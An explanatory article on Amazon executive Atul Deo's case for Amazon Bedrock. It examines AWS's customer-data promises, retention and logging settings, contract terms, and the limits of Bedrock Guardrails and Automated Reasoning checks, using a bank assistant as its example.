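# Atul Deo and Amazon's case to businesses for responsible generative AI

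## Who Atul Deo is and what Deo told business customers

Atul Deo is an Amazon executive who began speaking publicly for Amazon Bedrock in 2023. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs Bedrock as a service for companies that want to build products on generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. In podcasts and press interviews between 2023 and 2025, Deo explained to business customers why they could build on Bedrock. Those interviews show which worries Amazon's product managers thought they had to answer, and which they left to colleagues or company documents.

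Deo began as a software developer and worked at Yahoo before joining Amazon in 2014, according to *Atul Deo*, a profile on the website of the machine-learning podcast TWIML AI. His first job at Amazon was in corporate development, where he led several acquisitions. In 2018 he moved to the AWS machine-learning team as a product manager. There he helped launch and grow Transcribe, which turns speech into text; Contact Lens, which analyses calls to customer-service centres; and CodeWhisperer, which suggests code to programmers. He then worked on Bedrock.

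His present job is less clear. Interviewers in 2023 and 2024 called him general manager of Bedrock. In July 2025 the technology news site SiliconANGLE gave him two titles in three days. *Model mashups and AI agents* (2025) called him "director of product", and *Exclusive with Amazon Bedrock chief Atul Deo* (2025) called him head of Bedrock and of generative AI for AWS. Layers of management probably explain some of the difference. CRN's *AWS Loses Generative AI GM And Amazon Bedrock Leader* reported that a vice president, Vasi Philomin, was responsible for Bedrock until 2025. When AWS reorganised in December 2025, its chief executive put AI services under Dave Brown, and Deo was not among the seven group heads that GeekWire listed. It is safest to read Deo as a senior product manager describing a product, whose interviews do not bind AWS the way a contract does.

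### How Bedrock works: a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about fees, lost cards and loans. Training a language model from scratch would cost far too much, so the bank starts from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that companies can use or adapt for many tasks. Bedrock offers a range of these through one interface, and the bank can change models later without rebuilding the rest of the assistant. In November 2023, Amazon (2023) named Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Stability AI and itself as model providers, the companies that develop the models. Amazon's own models were then called Titan. OpenAI has since joined the providers, and AWS (2026) led its weekly roundup of 2 November with the arrival of GPT-6.1 Terra on Bedrock.

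Each time a customer types a question, the model runs and produces an answer. Engineers call this inference, and the bank typically pays for it by the amount of text going in and out.

The model has had no access to the bank's fee schedule, so if a customer asks what an overdraft costs, it may produce a fluent, confident-sounding answer with the wrong figure. This is called a hallucination, meaning output that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by the material supplied.

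The bank can bring in its own knowledge in two main ways. One is fine-tuning, or training the model further on the bank's own examples, perhaps a few thousand old questions with approved replies. This changes the model itself, so it suits tone and format better than fees that change every year. The other is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which leaves the model unchanged. Software cuts the bank's documents into passages, and a second model, called an embeddings model, turns each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The software converts each question the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the foundation model along with the question. Those passages should include the right fee, but the answer can still be wrong, because the search may fetch last year's schedule or the model may misread the passage.

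AWS customers who spoke to TechTarget thought well of Bedrock but feared wrong answers, weak data security and bias built into the models. TechTarget called hallucination a crucial roadblock to using the technology.

### CodeWhisperer and the first podcasts

Deo's most explicit published statement on responsible AI predates Bedrock. In 2022 he and a colleague, Ankur Desai, wrote AWS's *Introducing Amazon CodeWhisperer, the ML-powered coding companion*, which has a section on using AI responsibly that describes three features. A scanner looks for security flaws in code, whether a person or the tool wrote it. A reference tracker warns programmers when a suggestion resembles a particular piece of training code, and gives them the licence. A filter removes suggestions that show obvious bias. Deo and Desai give the example of the model suggesting a rule for recruiting software that breaks ties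 between candidates on improper grounds. The post contains no figures on how often the filter caught or missed such code. Deo's later published remarks seldom mention harm to people other than the customer, as this example does with job applicants.

The first of the Bedrock podcasts, TWIML AI's *The Enterprise LLM Landscape with Atul Deo* (2023), appeared on 31 July. It runs for 37 minutes, and its description lists the difficulty of training models inside a company, the advantages of ready-made ones, ways of dealing with hallucination, and RAG. AWS sponsored the episode, and TWIML AI ran an advertisement for AWS's AI products on the same page. Hard questions were therefore unlikely, though that does not make what Deo said untrue.

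On 6 December 2023 Deo appeared on another podcast, Eye on AI. The chapter list of *#160 Atul Deo* (2023) runs from CodeWhisperer through RAG and the databases behind it to the shortage of AI chips, and no chapter is about safety or privacy. A chapter list is a limited record of a 49-minute conversation, but it gives a fair idea of the emphasis.

### Why Amazon builds models and also sells its rivals'

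Between those two podcasts, Deo gave his fullest account of Amazon's strategy in Voicebot's *Amazon Bedrock GM Talks Generative AI Model Choice* (2023), published on 3 November. He imagined a customer trying to launch a customer-service chatbot that keeps having accuracy problems. If Amazon had no model of its own, it would have to depend on a partner to fix them. Deo said that building a model from scratch lets Amazon "roll up our sleeves and actually fix that issue ourselves". Amazon also sells other companies' models, he said, because no single model will be best at everything customers want and it did not wish to restrict them to Titan.

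Both points are reasonable, but the more freely a customer uses the choice of models that Deo advertised, the less his repair argument applies. If the bank's assistant runs on Titan and keeps misquoting fees, Amazon's engineers can investigate and change the model's training and release a better version. If it runs on Anthropic's Claude, they can improve the search, instructions and filters around the model, but they must ask Anthropic to change the model itself. The bank could switch to Titan, but that helps only if Titan does the job about as well. Deo's example was also hypothetical, and in the published excerpt he named no customer whose accuracy problem Amazon had solved this way.

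Amazon had commercial reasons too. In 2025 Deo told SiliconANGLE that Amazon had trained its newest Nova models, the successors to Titan, entirely on its own Trainium 2 chips, and said custom chips let AWS cut prices while improving its models. But many customers were asking for other companies' models. Scott Rosecrans, who ran AI sales at AWS before leaving for OpenAI, recalled in CRN's *5 Huge AWS Departures And Hires Of 2026* (2026) that the question he heard most was when OpenAI's models would reach Bedrock. This is one salesman's recollection, and he now works for OpenAI, but it suggests that a choice of models did more to sell Bedrock than the prospect of Amazon fixing its own models in-house.

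### 2024: hallucination and a question about ethics

The most useful interview is *Amazon Bedrock General Manager*, from the Chinese business outlet TMTPost. It dates from April 2024, because Deo said that a tool for comparing models would launch fully the next day, and ZK Research's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* dates that launch to April. TMTPost published the questions and answers, edited for length, and the interviewer pressed Deo a little.

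The interviewer said some papers had found that RAG alone does not cure hallucination, and asked how a company should measure the problem and its effects. Deo conceded the first point. He said Amazon could reduce the impact of hallucination but "cannot completely eliminate" it, and he expected research to bring further progress. He did not address measurement, at least in the edited text. His admission is candid for someone selling the product, and a buyer should believe it. A bank that offers the public an assistant has to plan for some wrong answers, decide which ones it can tolerate, and give customers a way to reach a person.

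Deo's examples of success are hard to square with that concession, because both come from settings where a false sentence could do real damage. He told TMTPost that the New York Stock Exchange was using Bedrock to turn dense regulatory filings into plain language, and that Netsmart, a supplier of electronic health records, had halved the time it took to manage patients' records. He gave no error rate for either example.

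Deo did offer a method for choosing a model. A customer can give several models the same prompts and compare the replies, run automatic tests on standard datasets or its own, or have its staff judge the answers. Bedrock then produces a report. For the bank, a sensible trial would use real questions from its call centre, including awkward ones, and have staff who know the fee schedule judge the answers. Deo also said that large companies find this sort of work harder than small ones do, because their data is scattered and inconsistent. RAG draws on that same data, so if two departments keep different versions of the fee schedule, the bank can't find out which is correct by switching to a better model.

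TMTPost then asked what AWS had done about AI ethics. Deo answered that AWS was working closely with several government organisations, that its Titan image generator put invisible watermarks in pictures so that people could tell a machine had made them, and that it was cooperating with other bodies on responsible use. He did not name any of these organisations. The watermark is a real feature, but it doesn't apply to a text assistant like the bank's.

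Deo discussed similar topics in a video interview the same year. According to the synopsis from Techstrong AI, a video series for technology managers, Deo described the choice of models, RAG, the new comparison tool and Bedrock Guardrails, which are configurable filters on what enters and leaves a model.

### 2025: cost, and several models at once

By July 2025 Deo's emphasis had shifted to cost. Models improved every few weeks, he told SiliconANGLE, but "customers won't deploy them unless the economics pencil out". He described ways to cut the cost of inference: storing the repeated part of a prompt so that the customer does not pay for it again, running large jobs overnight at half price, and sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. He also described distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers. A customer supplies 30 or 40 sample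 prompts, he said, and Amazon generates about ten times as many for the large model to answer.

Savings of this kind affect reliability, although Deo's published remarks do not connect the two. A small model that learns from a large one can also learn its mistakes. With routing, software decides which questions are easy, and a question about an overdraft may look easy but depend on an exception in the small print. Deo expected customers to combine more and more models in one workflow, which would give the bank more places to check for the cause of a wrong answer. AWS continued in this direction on 1 December 2026, when it introduced a routing tool that can cut inference costs by up to half compared with always using the strongest model, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026).

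Deo did talk about safeguards in these interviews. He said AWS had long used formal methods, or mathematical proof, in its security tools, and he conceded that its records of what AI agents do were only a start.

### What counted as responsibility

In these interviews, being responsible mostly meant giving customers a product that works and that they control. Deo talked most about reliability, and was franker about its limits than salespeople usually are. Deo's next most common topic was control, meaning customers' ability to choose, test and replace models.

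Confidentiality was central to Amazon's pitch, but Deo's quoted remarks contain little about it. Summaries of his talks mention data security, including one that AWS wrote for an undated fireside chat. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, said plainly that customer data would not train the base models, in InformationWeek's *Selipsky at AWS re:Invent on Securing Data in the GenAI World*. Confidentiality is still a selling point, and Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on 2 December, offers regulated industries the option of running Claude inside their own data centres. Confidentiality now also depends on which model a customer chooses. Securosis, a security research firm, found that two of Anthropic's models were available on Bedrock only to customers who agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic.

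In his printed interviews about Bedrock, Deo says little about the people affected by his customers' AI systems. In a statement on responsible generative AI, Amazon listed concerns including fairness, toxicity, intellectual property and appropriate use, along with accuracy and privacy, and admitted that it did not have all the answers. Deo had written about bias and licensing in 2022, but in the interviews he does not discuss whether an assistant might treat some of a bank's customers worse than others, what a criminal might do with the same models, or the larger dangers that some researchers see in very capable AI. He mentions jobs once, from a founder's perspective, telling SiliconANGLE that one person would someday run a multibillion-dollar company with these tools and calling it "a matter of when, not if".

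This is partly because AWS had other people for those subjects. Diya Wynn led its responsible-AI practice and worked with clients on fairness and bias, as she described in Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023). Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also works with Amazon, appeared on the TWIML AI podcast, as Deo did. In the episode *Responsible AI in the Generative Era with Michael Kearns*, he discussed the measurements behind AI Service Cards, the documents in which Amazon states a service's intended uses and limits.

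Deo doesn't mention those cards in his published remarks, or the White House commitments, the eight voluntary promises on AI that Amazon and six other companies made on 21 July 2023. Those parts of the message come from Amazon's documents. He may have discussed them in the three 2023 podcasts, which run to nearly two and a half hours in total and have only short written summaries. But none of the summaries lists either subject, and the first podcast came out ten days after Amazon made the commitments.

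## How to check the promise that customer data is not used for training

Amazon makes its promise about customer data most simply on AWS's product page *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, which states that Bedrock "never shares your data with model providers or uses it to train foundation ...". AWS's support article *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that Bedrock does not store inputs and outputs and that no human has access to them.

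AWS makes four claims about customer data: no training, no sharing, no storage and no human access. Any of these can be false while the others are true, though people often treat them as one claim. AWS could keep the bank's prompts for a month to look for abuse, and have an employee read some of them, without training any model on them. Bedrock now works this way for some models, so the support article is out of date.

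### What the contract covers

The two documents that bind AWS are the Customer Agreement and the Service Terms. Under clause 1.4 of the Agreement (1 June 2026 version), AWS may access or use a customer's content only as necessary to maintain or provide its services or to obey the law. AWS also promises not to disclose that content to any third party unless the law requires it.

Neither clause 1.4 nor the Service Terms' section on Bedrock mentions training. The no-training promise comes from reading clause 1.4 together with section 50.3 of the Service Terms, which lists the AI services whose customer content AWS may use "to develop and improve" its technology. The permission covers only the listed services, and Bedrock isn't one of them. AWS would struggle to argue that training a model counts as "maintaining" Bedrock when it thought it needed separate permission to improve other services.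 This reading is strong, but a cautious lawyer might still ask for a plainer sentence. AWS has one for its own models, but it is outside the contract. *Amazon Model Training & Privacy* says prompts and outputs do not train the underlying models "unless a customer consents".

The contract explicitly bans sharing. The claims about storage and human access are weaker, because the Agreement lets AWS handle content where the service requires it, and the Service Terms now allow storage and review for certain models. On its general privacy page, AWS says it bars its staff from remote access to customer data except at a customer's request, to prevent fraud and abuse, or to meet legal demands. Only AWS's documentation describes Bedrock's "zero operator access" design, which is meant to keep AWS staff from accessing prompts.

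AWS can amend the Agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect at once, and it tells customers to check the website regularly. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, had captured 26 versions of the AWS Service Terms by October 2026. The Agreement overrides earlier statements, written or verbal, so a customer could not hold AWS to something Deo said on a podcast. If a large bank has negotiated its own contract, its lawyers should start there.

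### One prompt from the bank's assistant

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant what it costs to go overdrawn. The bank's software sends Bedrock the question, the relevant passages from the fee schedule, and perhaps the customer's account type.

AWS first checks whether the bank's rules allow the software to call that model. The bank writes these rules and is responsible for them. If they are loose, any employee or program inside the bank may be able to send customer data to any model.

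The request then travels to Bedrock. Defra, the UK environment department, notes in its summary of the service, *Amazon Bedrock*, that the bank can use a private connection, called PrivateLink, to keep this traffic off the public internet. AWS encrypts the data in transit and in storage, and its key-management service lets the bank control encryption keys. Encryption protects the bank against someone who taps the line or steals a disk. It protects much less against whoever operates the computer running the model, because the model needs readable text.

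A separate barrier keeps the bank's data from the model provider. AWS runs each provider's models in an AWS account that the provider cannot enter, so Claude can answer the overdraft question without Anthropic receiving it. According to AWS's *Security*, a documentation page for one of its application-building tools, providers cannot see Bedrock's service logs either. AWS may tell a provider how a customer uses its model, as long as it leaves out the content.

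A bank that must keep data in one country should also check where the model runs. Some set-ups use cross-region inference, which sends the request to whichever AWS location has capacity. If the model's rules require data to be stored, the stored copy stays in the location that processed the request.

Automated classifiers may screen the exchange for abuse. The answer then returns to the bank, which owns it under the Service Terms. AWS's handling of its own copy depends on the model and on a setting that AWS's *Data retention* describes. In "none" mode, AWS writes no prompt or response to lasting storage. In "default" mode, each model's policy applies. A third mode, "aws_review", lets AWS keep the exchange and have its staff read it. If the bank chooses "none" and a developer calls a model that requires storage, Bedrock rejects the request.

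This is a real control, but it is easy to set up badly. The setting covers one AWS region at a time, so a bank that chooses "none" for Ireland and later starts using Frankfurt gets each model's default there. Bedrock's Responses API also stores conversations by default so that software can retrieve them later. Turning that feature off does not guarantee that AWS keeps nothing, because some models still retain data for safety checks. AWS advises customers who need a guarantee to set the mode to "none". A bank can also write an organisation-wide rule that stops its developers from choosing anything else, but it still has to set "none" in each region it uses.

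A separate exception covers child sexual abuse material. If Bedrock detects what appears to be such material in an image, AWS may store and review the image to decide what it shows, and may report it to the authorities.

### What the logs record

In its July 2025 interview with Deo, SiliconANGLE wrote that AWS logs every Bedrock prompt and response in CloudTrail, the activity record for a customer's AWS account. This is the reporter's statement, not Deo's, and AWS's documentation contradicts it. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the caller, time, internet address and model, but not the prompt or response.

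To keep the text, a customer has to turn on a different feature. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes this feature, which is off by default and saves full requests and responses in the customer's own account. The bank may well want it, since nobody can investigate a wrong answer about fees without knowing the question and the passages the model received. But the bank would then have to protect a growing archive of its customers' financial worries.

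Bedrock now has two entry points for software. On the newer one, bedrock-mantle, CloudTrail does not keep even the basic record of model calls unless the customer turns that on and pays for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. The feature that saves full text does not cover bedrock-mantle at all. A bank that moved its assistant there without noticing this could lose its audit trail while the assistant kept working normally.

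### Fine-tuning makes a private copy

Fine-tuning is training on customer data, so here the promise can only mean that the data changes the bank's copy of the model and not the original.

Say the bank supplies 3,000 old questions with approved replies. According to a walk-through on AWS Community, the training process has read-only access to the customer's account. When training ends, the new model goes into dedicated storage linked to the AWS-held account where the provider's models run. The bank can then call the new model much as it would call the original.

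The contract gives the bank exclusive use of the customised model and bars the model provider from accessing it. AWS may access or use the model only to maintain or provide Bedrock or to comply with the law. AWS also states that data used to customise its own models is not used to train the original models, and this statement has no exception for consent.

None of this prevents the bank's own fine-tuned copy of the model from revealing customer data. A fine-tuned model can sometimes repeat pieces of its training examples, so if those 3,000 questions contain names and account details, someone using the assistant might extract them. The bank should remove such details before fine-tuning and limit who can call the model. If the bank uses retrieval-augmented generation instead, the retrieved passages are part of the prompt and fall under the same retention rules.

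### The models with different terms

In December 2024 the documentation still assured all customers that Bedrock did not store or log prompts, train AWS models on them or pass them to third parties. The software developer Simon Willison quoted this assurance on his blog (Willison, 2024). The Service Terms of May 2026 mentioned automated abuse detection but did not mention keeping prompts for it.

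On 1 June AWS changed this by giving itself the right to store inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse (see the comparison of the two versions in ConductAtlas, 2026). On 9 June it limited this right to named models, but added that to use some Anthropic models, customers would have to consent to the transfer of their content to Anthropic. ConductAtlas also preserved that wording.

The reason was Claude Fable 5, which arrived on Bedrock at the same time, along with a sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic required 30 days' data retention and human review, which it said it needed to catch new kinds of attack. AWS required customers to opt into data sharing before calling Fable 5. Securosis criticised this requirement, and its researcher Chris Farris argued that it removed the main reason to buy Bedrock, its position as a neutral party between companies and model providers. InfoQ's *Claude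 Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected customers' objections. A German user called the condition a deal breaker, and another customer asked whether health data could lawfully go to Anthropic under an agreement signed only with AWS.

The objections were reasonable, but the promise not to use customer data for training remained in place. Anthropic wanted the data for safety checks. AWS had dropped the other three claims for these two models.

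The arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request, citing a US export-control directive. On 1 September, as ConductAtlas recorded, AWS deleted the clause on transfers to Anthropic from the Service Terms. It kept its own right to review. When Fable 5.1 launched in September, AWS said that Amazon's own staff would review the data and that it would stay inside AWS. In the current documentation, these new conditions apply to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

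AWS says only that Bedrock does not share content with model providers "today". Customers who opted into sharing in June can leave that setting in place, and AWS says it no longer causes content to be shared. But the setting still records a permission that AWS could use if its policy changed again. AWS recommends switching to the newer mode where possible, and the bank should do so.

AWS's pages also differ on which data AWS may review. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days but that staff may review only what a classifier flags. On the retention page, AWS says it may review data "on any request". A bank should assume the broader policy applies until AWS confirms the narrower one in writing.

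Some customers can avoid having their traffic stored through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which AWS built with Anthropic (AWS, 2026). For Fable 5 and 5.1, that exemption ends on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep these customers' traffic too, though it plans to let them hold the data in their own storage under their own encryption keys.

OpenAI's models on Bedrock are exceptions too, like Anthropic's, except for four open-weight ones. AWS keeps flagged traffic to these OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated checks. If the bank chose GPT-6.1 Terra for its assistant, AWS would keep no copy of most overdraft questions, but it would keep any that a classifier flagged.

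### Transcribe, CodeWhisperer and the opt-out

Deo's earlier products fall under different rules. Amazon Transcribe is on the section 50.3 list, so AWS may store the content customers process with it and use that content to improve the service. AWS may also use content that is not personal data to improve other AI technology at AWS and its affiliates, and may store content outside the region the customer chose. The list also includes Comprehend, Lex, Polly, Rekognition, Textract and Translate. Transcribe Medical is exempt.

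Unlike Bedrock, Transcribe by default lets AWS keep customer data to improve its services. Customers can refuse by setting an opt-out policy for their whole organisation, but they have to know that they need one. For example, a bank that wants better training examples might run a year of recorded calls through Transcribe before fine-tuning a model on Bedrock. The fine-tuning would stay private, but AWS may already have kept the recordings.

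Section 50 of the May 2026 terms does not mention CodeWhisperer because AWS had merged it into Amazon Q Developer in 2024. Unless the user opts out, AWS may use prompts and responses from the free tier of Q Developer to make improvements, including by training models on content that contains no personal data. The terms do not show how AWS treated code from CodeWhisperer's users in earlier years. For the bank today, the practical risk is that a programmer will paste internal code into the free tier because approval for the paid tier takes a week.

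Defra's summary mentions a Bedrock control over whether knowledge-base data, the documents a company supplies for retrieval, is used to improve the service. But Section 50.3 gives AWS no right to use Bedrock content that way, so a customer who finds such a setting should ask AWS what it does.

### Whether the promise sets Amazon apart

Anthropic also makes the no-training promise, and more directly, so the promise does not set Amazon apart. Under its commercial terms, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content". Anthropic also gives 30 days before most changes to those terms take effect, whereas AWS's changes apply as soon as it posts them.

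These terms apply to business customers, not to people using the consumer version of Claude. Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that since September 2025 Anthropic may train on consumers' chats unless they switch this off. The protection the bank paid for therefore doesn't cover work that an employee does in a personal account.

Where Bedrock does differ is in who holds the data, and even that depends on the model and on how the customer reaches it.

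| Route | Training on prompts | Storage for safety checks | Who may see the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | No | None | No routine review |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | No | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated checks by AWS |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock | No | All traffic, up to 30 days, unless exempt | AWS staff |
| Claude Platform on AWS | No, under Anthropic's terms | Set by Anthropic | Anthropic |

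A hurried buyer could easily misread the last row. Claude Platform on AWS has AWS in its name and appears on an AWS bill, but its customers agree that Anthropic will process their content outside AWS, in a location Anthropic chooses. Fable 5.1 is available both on this platform and on Bedrock.

With most models on Bedrock, the company that made the model never receives the prompt, whereas Anthropic does when a business buys from it directly. This is especially useful for a bank that wants to try models from several companies without vetting each one as a holder of its customers' data. With the Fable models, the only advantage is a choice of who reviews the prompts, because Anthropic attaches retention and review conditions wherever it offers them. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have their own business terms, and even if those include a no-training clause, a buyer would still need to ask how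 long the company keeps prompts, who can read them and where they go.

### What a customer can check

The bank can confirm a lot for itself in an afternoon. It can query Bedrock for the retention mode that applies to each model in each region, then set the mode to "none" and confirm that a call to Fable 5.2 fails. It can try to reach a model from an account without permission, and cut the assistant's route to the public internet to see whether the private connection still works. It can also check that its opt-out policy covers Transcribe and that its logs contain what it expects.

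These tests show that the controls respond, but they cannot show that AWS deleted a prompt, that no employee read it, or that it never entered a training set. A customer could put an invented phrase into thousands of prompts and later check whether a new model produces it. It would be alarming if the model did, but failing to produce the phrase would prove little, because models can't reproduce most of their training data.

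For the rest, the bank relies on AWS's word and on auditors. AWS lists SOC reports, in which outside accountants examine a company's controls, and FedRAMP High, a US government security approval. It also lists GDPR and HIPAA, but those are laws, and a customer can break them while using a compliant service. The bank should ask for the SOC report and check whether it covers Bedrock and whether the auditors tested the barrier around the model accounts and the limits on staff access. Auditors who test access controls may still not check what data was used for training.

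If AWS broke the promise, its standard contract would generally cap damages at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits and the value of the data. A bank that spends $300,000 a year on Bedrock could recover at most about that much, however many of its customers' conversations AWS had used for training.

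## How to judge the safeguards on what models say and do

A bank's assistant could quote the wrong overdraft fee even if Amazon kept every promise about customer data. For wrong and harmful answers, Amazon offers the Bedrock Guardrails filters. How much they protect the bank depends on which filters the bank turns on and what its own software does with the results.

### What Guardrails checks, and when

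When someone types a question, Guardrails checks it against all the filters the bank has turned on. If a filter finds a problem, the person sees a message the bank has prepared instead of an answer from the model. Otherwise the model answers, and Guardrails checks the answer too. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Guardrails may then pass the answer on unchanged, replace it with the prepared message or mask personal details.

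AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of safeguard. Content filters detect hate, insults, sexual material, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model. Denied topics are subjects that a business describes and wants to keep out of conversations, such as investment advice. Word filters block exact words or phrases, and sensitive-information filters detect details such as addresses and dates of birth. To assess accuracy, contextual grounding checks compare an answer with the documents the model received, and Automated Reasoning checks test it against rules written in formal logic.

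The bank chooses the filters and sets their strength. A strict setting for insults will stop more abuse but also block more messages from customers who are just angry about a fee. A guardrail needs only one filter, so a company that blocks only swearing can truthfully tell a buyer that it uses Bedrock Guardrails.

Guardrails does not check reasoning content, the steps some models write out before they answer, so the bank should not show that text to customers. If the bank logs full prompts, the logs will show what Guardrails blocked in plain text, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*.

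### From harmful content to wrong answers

AWS previewed Guardrails at re:Invent, its annual conference, in November 2023. Futurum Group's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI* described two features of that version, content filters and a list of denied topics. Neither would catch an answer that misstated an overdraft fee, because the answer would be polite and on an allowed topic.

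AWS added grounding checks in July 2024. These give each answer two scores, one for how well the source material supports it and one for whether it addresses the question. The customer sets a minimum for each, and Guardrails blocks answers that fall short. The technology news site The Stack quoted AWS's advice that a public-facing financial application may need a high minimum.

AWS claimed that the new check could filter more than 75% of hallucinated responses when a model summarises documents or answers from retrieved passages, ZK Research reported. Even if that is accurate, almost a quarter could get through. The check also treats the source as correct, so if the search retrieves last year's fee schedule, an answer quoting last year's fee counts as grounded.

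AWS previewed Automated Reasoning checks in December 2024 and fully released them in August 2025. According to BetaKit's *Wrong answers only*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that 90% accuracy had been acceptable in a trial but was not in a live product. Amazon (2024) called the feature the "first and only" safeguard of its kind, but BetaKit, whose travel to the preview event Amazon supported, noted that Microsoft and Google had released similar features in 2024.

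### How Automated Reasoning checks work

Suppose the bank refunds an overdraft fee on a personal account if the customer asks within 60 days. The bank uploads its refund policy, and Bedrock extracts variables and rules from it. Here it needs three variables: whether the account is personal, how many days have passed since the charge, and whether a refund is due. The rule is that a refund is due if the account is personal and no more than 60 days have passed. Bedrock stores this in a standard notation for formal logic.

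A customer writes that the bank charged a fee to a personal account three weeks ago and asks for it back, and the assistant agrees. Several language models separately translate this exchange into the policy's variables. They take the premises (a personal account and 21 days since the charge) from the customer's question, and the claim that a refund is due from the assistant's answer.

A program called a solver then checks whether, given the rules and premises, the claim could be true and whether it could be false. The result names below come from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*.

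| Could the claim be true? | Could it be false? | Result | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Valid | Personal account, 21 days, and the assistant agrees to a refund |
| No | Yes | Invalid | The same customer, but the assistant refuses |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable | The customer doesn't mention the type of account, and the assistant agrees |
| No | No | Impossible | The customer describes the account as both personal and not personal |

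If the translating models disagree too much, the result is "translation ambiguous" instead. A valid or invalid result comes with the rules that support or contradict the answer, whereas the grounding check's scores come with no such explanation. The bank can keep these rules for an auditor or send them back to the model and ask it to try again.

But the rules also need to cover cases where a request should be refused. If the customer asks after 90 days and the assistant agrees to a refund, the answer is wrong, but the result is "satisfiable" because the rule covers only cases where a refund is due. The bank needs a second rule stating that no refund is due after 60 days. AWS's own example has the same gap. Its rule grants parental leave to full-time staff with more than 12 months' service, but on its own it would not contradict a promise of leave to someone with six months' service.

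### What the checks miss

The solver cannot detect a wrong rule. If the bank shortens its refund period to 30 days and nobody updates the policy, the check will still prove that a customer on day 45 is owed a refund. Bedrock can also extract a rule incorrectly, so AWS supplies a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from. Someone who understands refunds can use the report to find mistakes without knowing logic.

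In June 2026 AWS introduced a tool that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). The customer approves each change. This should save a lot of work, but if the customer writes a test with the wrong expected answer, the tool will try to change the rules to match that answer.

Translation is another weak point. If the models turn "three months ago" into 3 days, the solver will approve a refund that the bank does not owe. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors and advises customers to describe each variable in detail, including its units.

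The check also covers only what the policy's variables can express. If the assistant correctly promises a refund and adds that the money will arrive tomorrow, the result can still be "valid", because the policy has no variable for delivery dates. The findings include a list of the parts that Bedrock recognised but could not translate, and the bank's software should check it. The solver also cannot verify the date the customer gives for the charge, so the bank has to look that up.

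Automated Reasoning checks only return findings and never block an answer, which is their most important limit for a buyer. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the buyer's own software must use the findings to send the answer, rewrite it or ask a question. If the bank's developers turn on the feature but write no code to act on the findings, the bank's customers will receive the invalid answers too. The checks also work only in US English and can't start until the answer is complete, which adds a delay.

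AWS's marketing blurs these limits. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) says that such tools "are not guessing or predicting accuracy". That is true of the solver but not of the language models that prepare its input. The promise of "provably truthful responses" on AWS's product page is too strong.

Deo was referring to validating permissions when he mentioned AWS's long use of formal methods, and SiliconANGLE gave the example of IAM Access Analyzer, a tool that examines who can reach a customer's data and systems on AWS. Byron Cook's group at AWS built the foundations of both that tool and Automated Reasoning checks, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails*. However, access permissions are easier to translate into logic than bank customers' free-form writing, because engineers write them in a precise language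 that software can convert without guessing what anyone meant. AWS's record with permissions is therefore a good reason to trust the solver, but little evidence that the translation is accurate.

### The 88%, 99% and 99.9% figures

AWS says Guardrails helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. It published the figure in March 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*. The product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, repeats it without giving a test set, method or false-alarm rate. Because of the "up to", 88% is the best case, and it doesn't measure how well Guardrails catches wrong fees.

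An earlier figure of 85% shows why the method matters. ZK Research reported that Guardrails blocked up to 85% of harmful content "compared to" the models' own protection, while The Stack reported that it blocked as much as 85% more than that protection did. If a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests by itself, blocking 85% more would bring the total to 74, while blocking 85% of the remainder would bring it to 91.

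The 99% figure is even harder to interpret. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which is different from catching wrong ones. The headline of AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), however, suggests that the check is right 99 times in 100. Neither announcement explains how AWS measured the figure.

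In a hypothetical example, the assistant gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the check is 99% accurate on both right and wrong answers. It would catch 198 errors and miss 2, but it would also flag 98 correct answers. Most banks would be very happy with that result, even though about a third of the 296 warnings would be false alarms.

If the 99% applies only to correct answers, however, the check would still raise 98 false alarms, but the bank could not tell from the 99% figure how many of the 200 errors it would catch. If the 99% is overall accuracy, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a check that approved every answer would be right 98% of the time.

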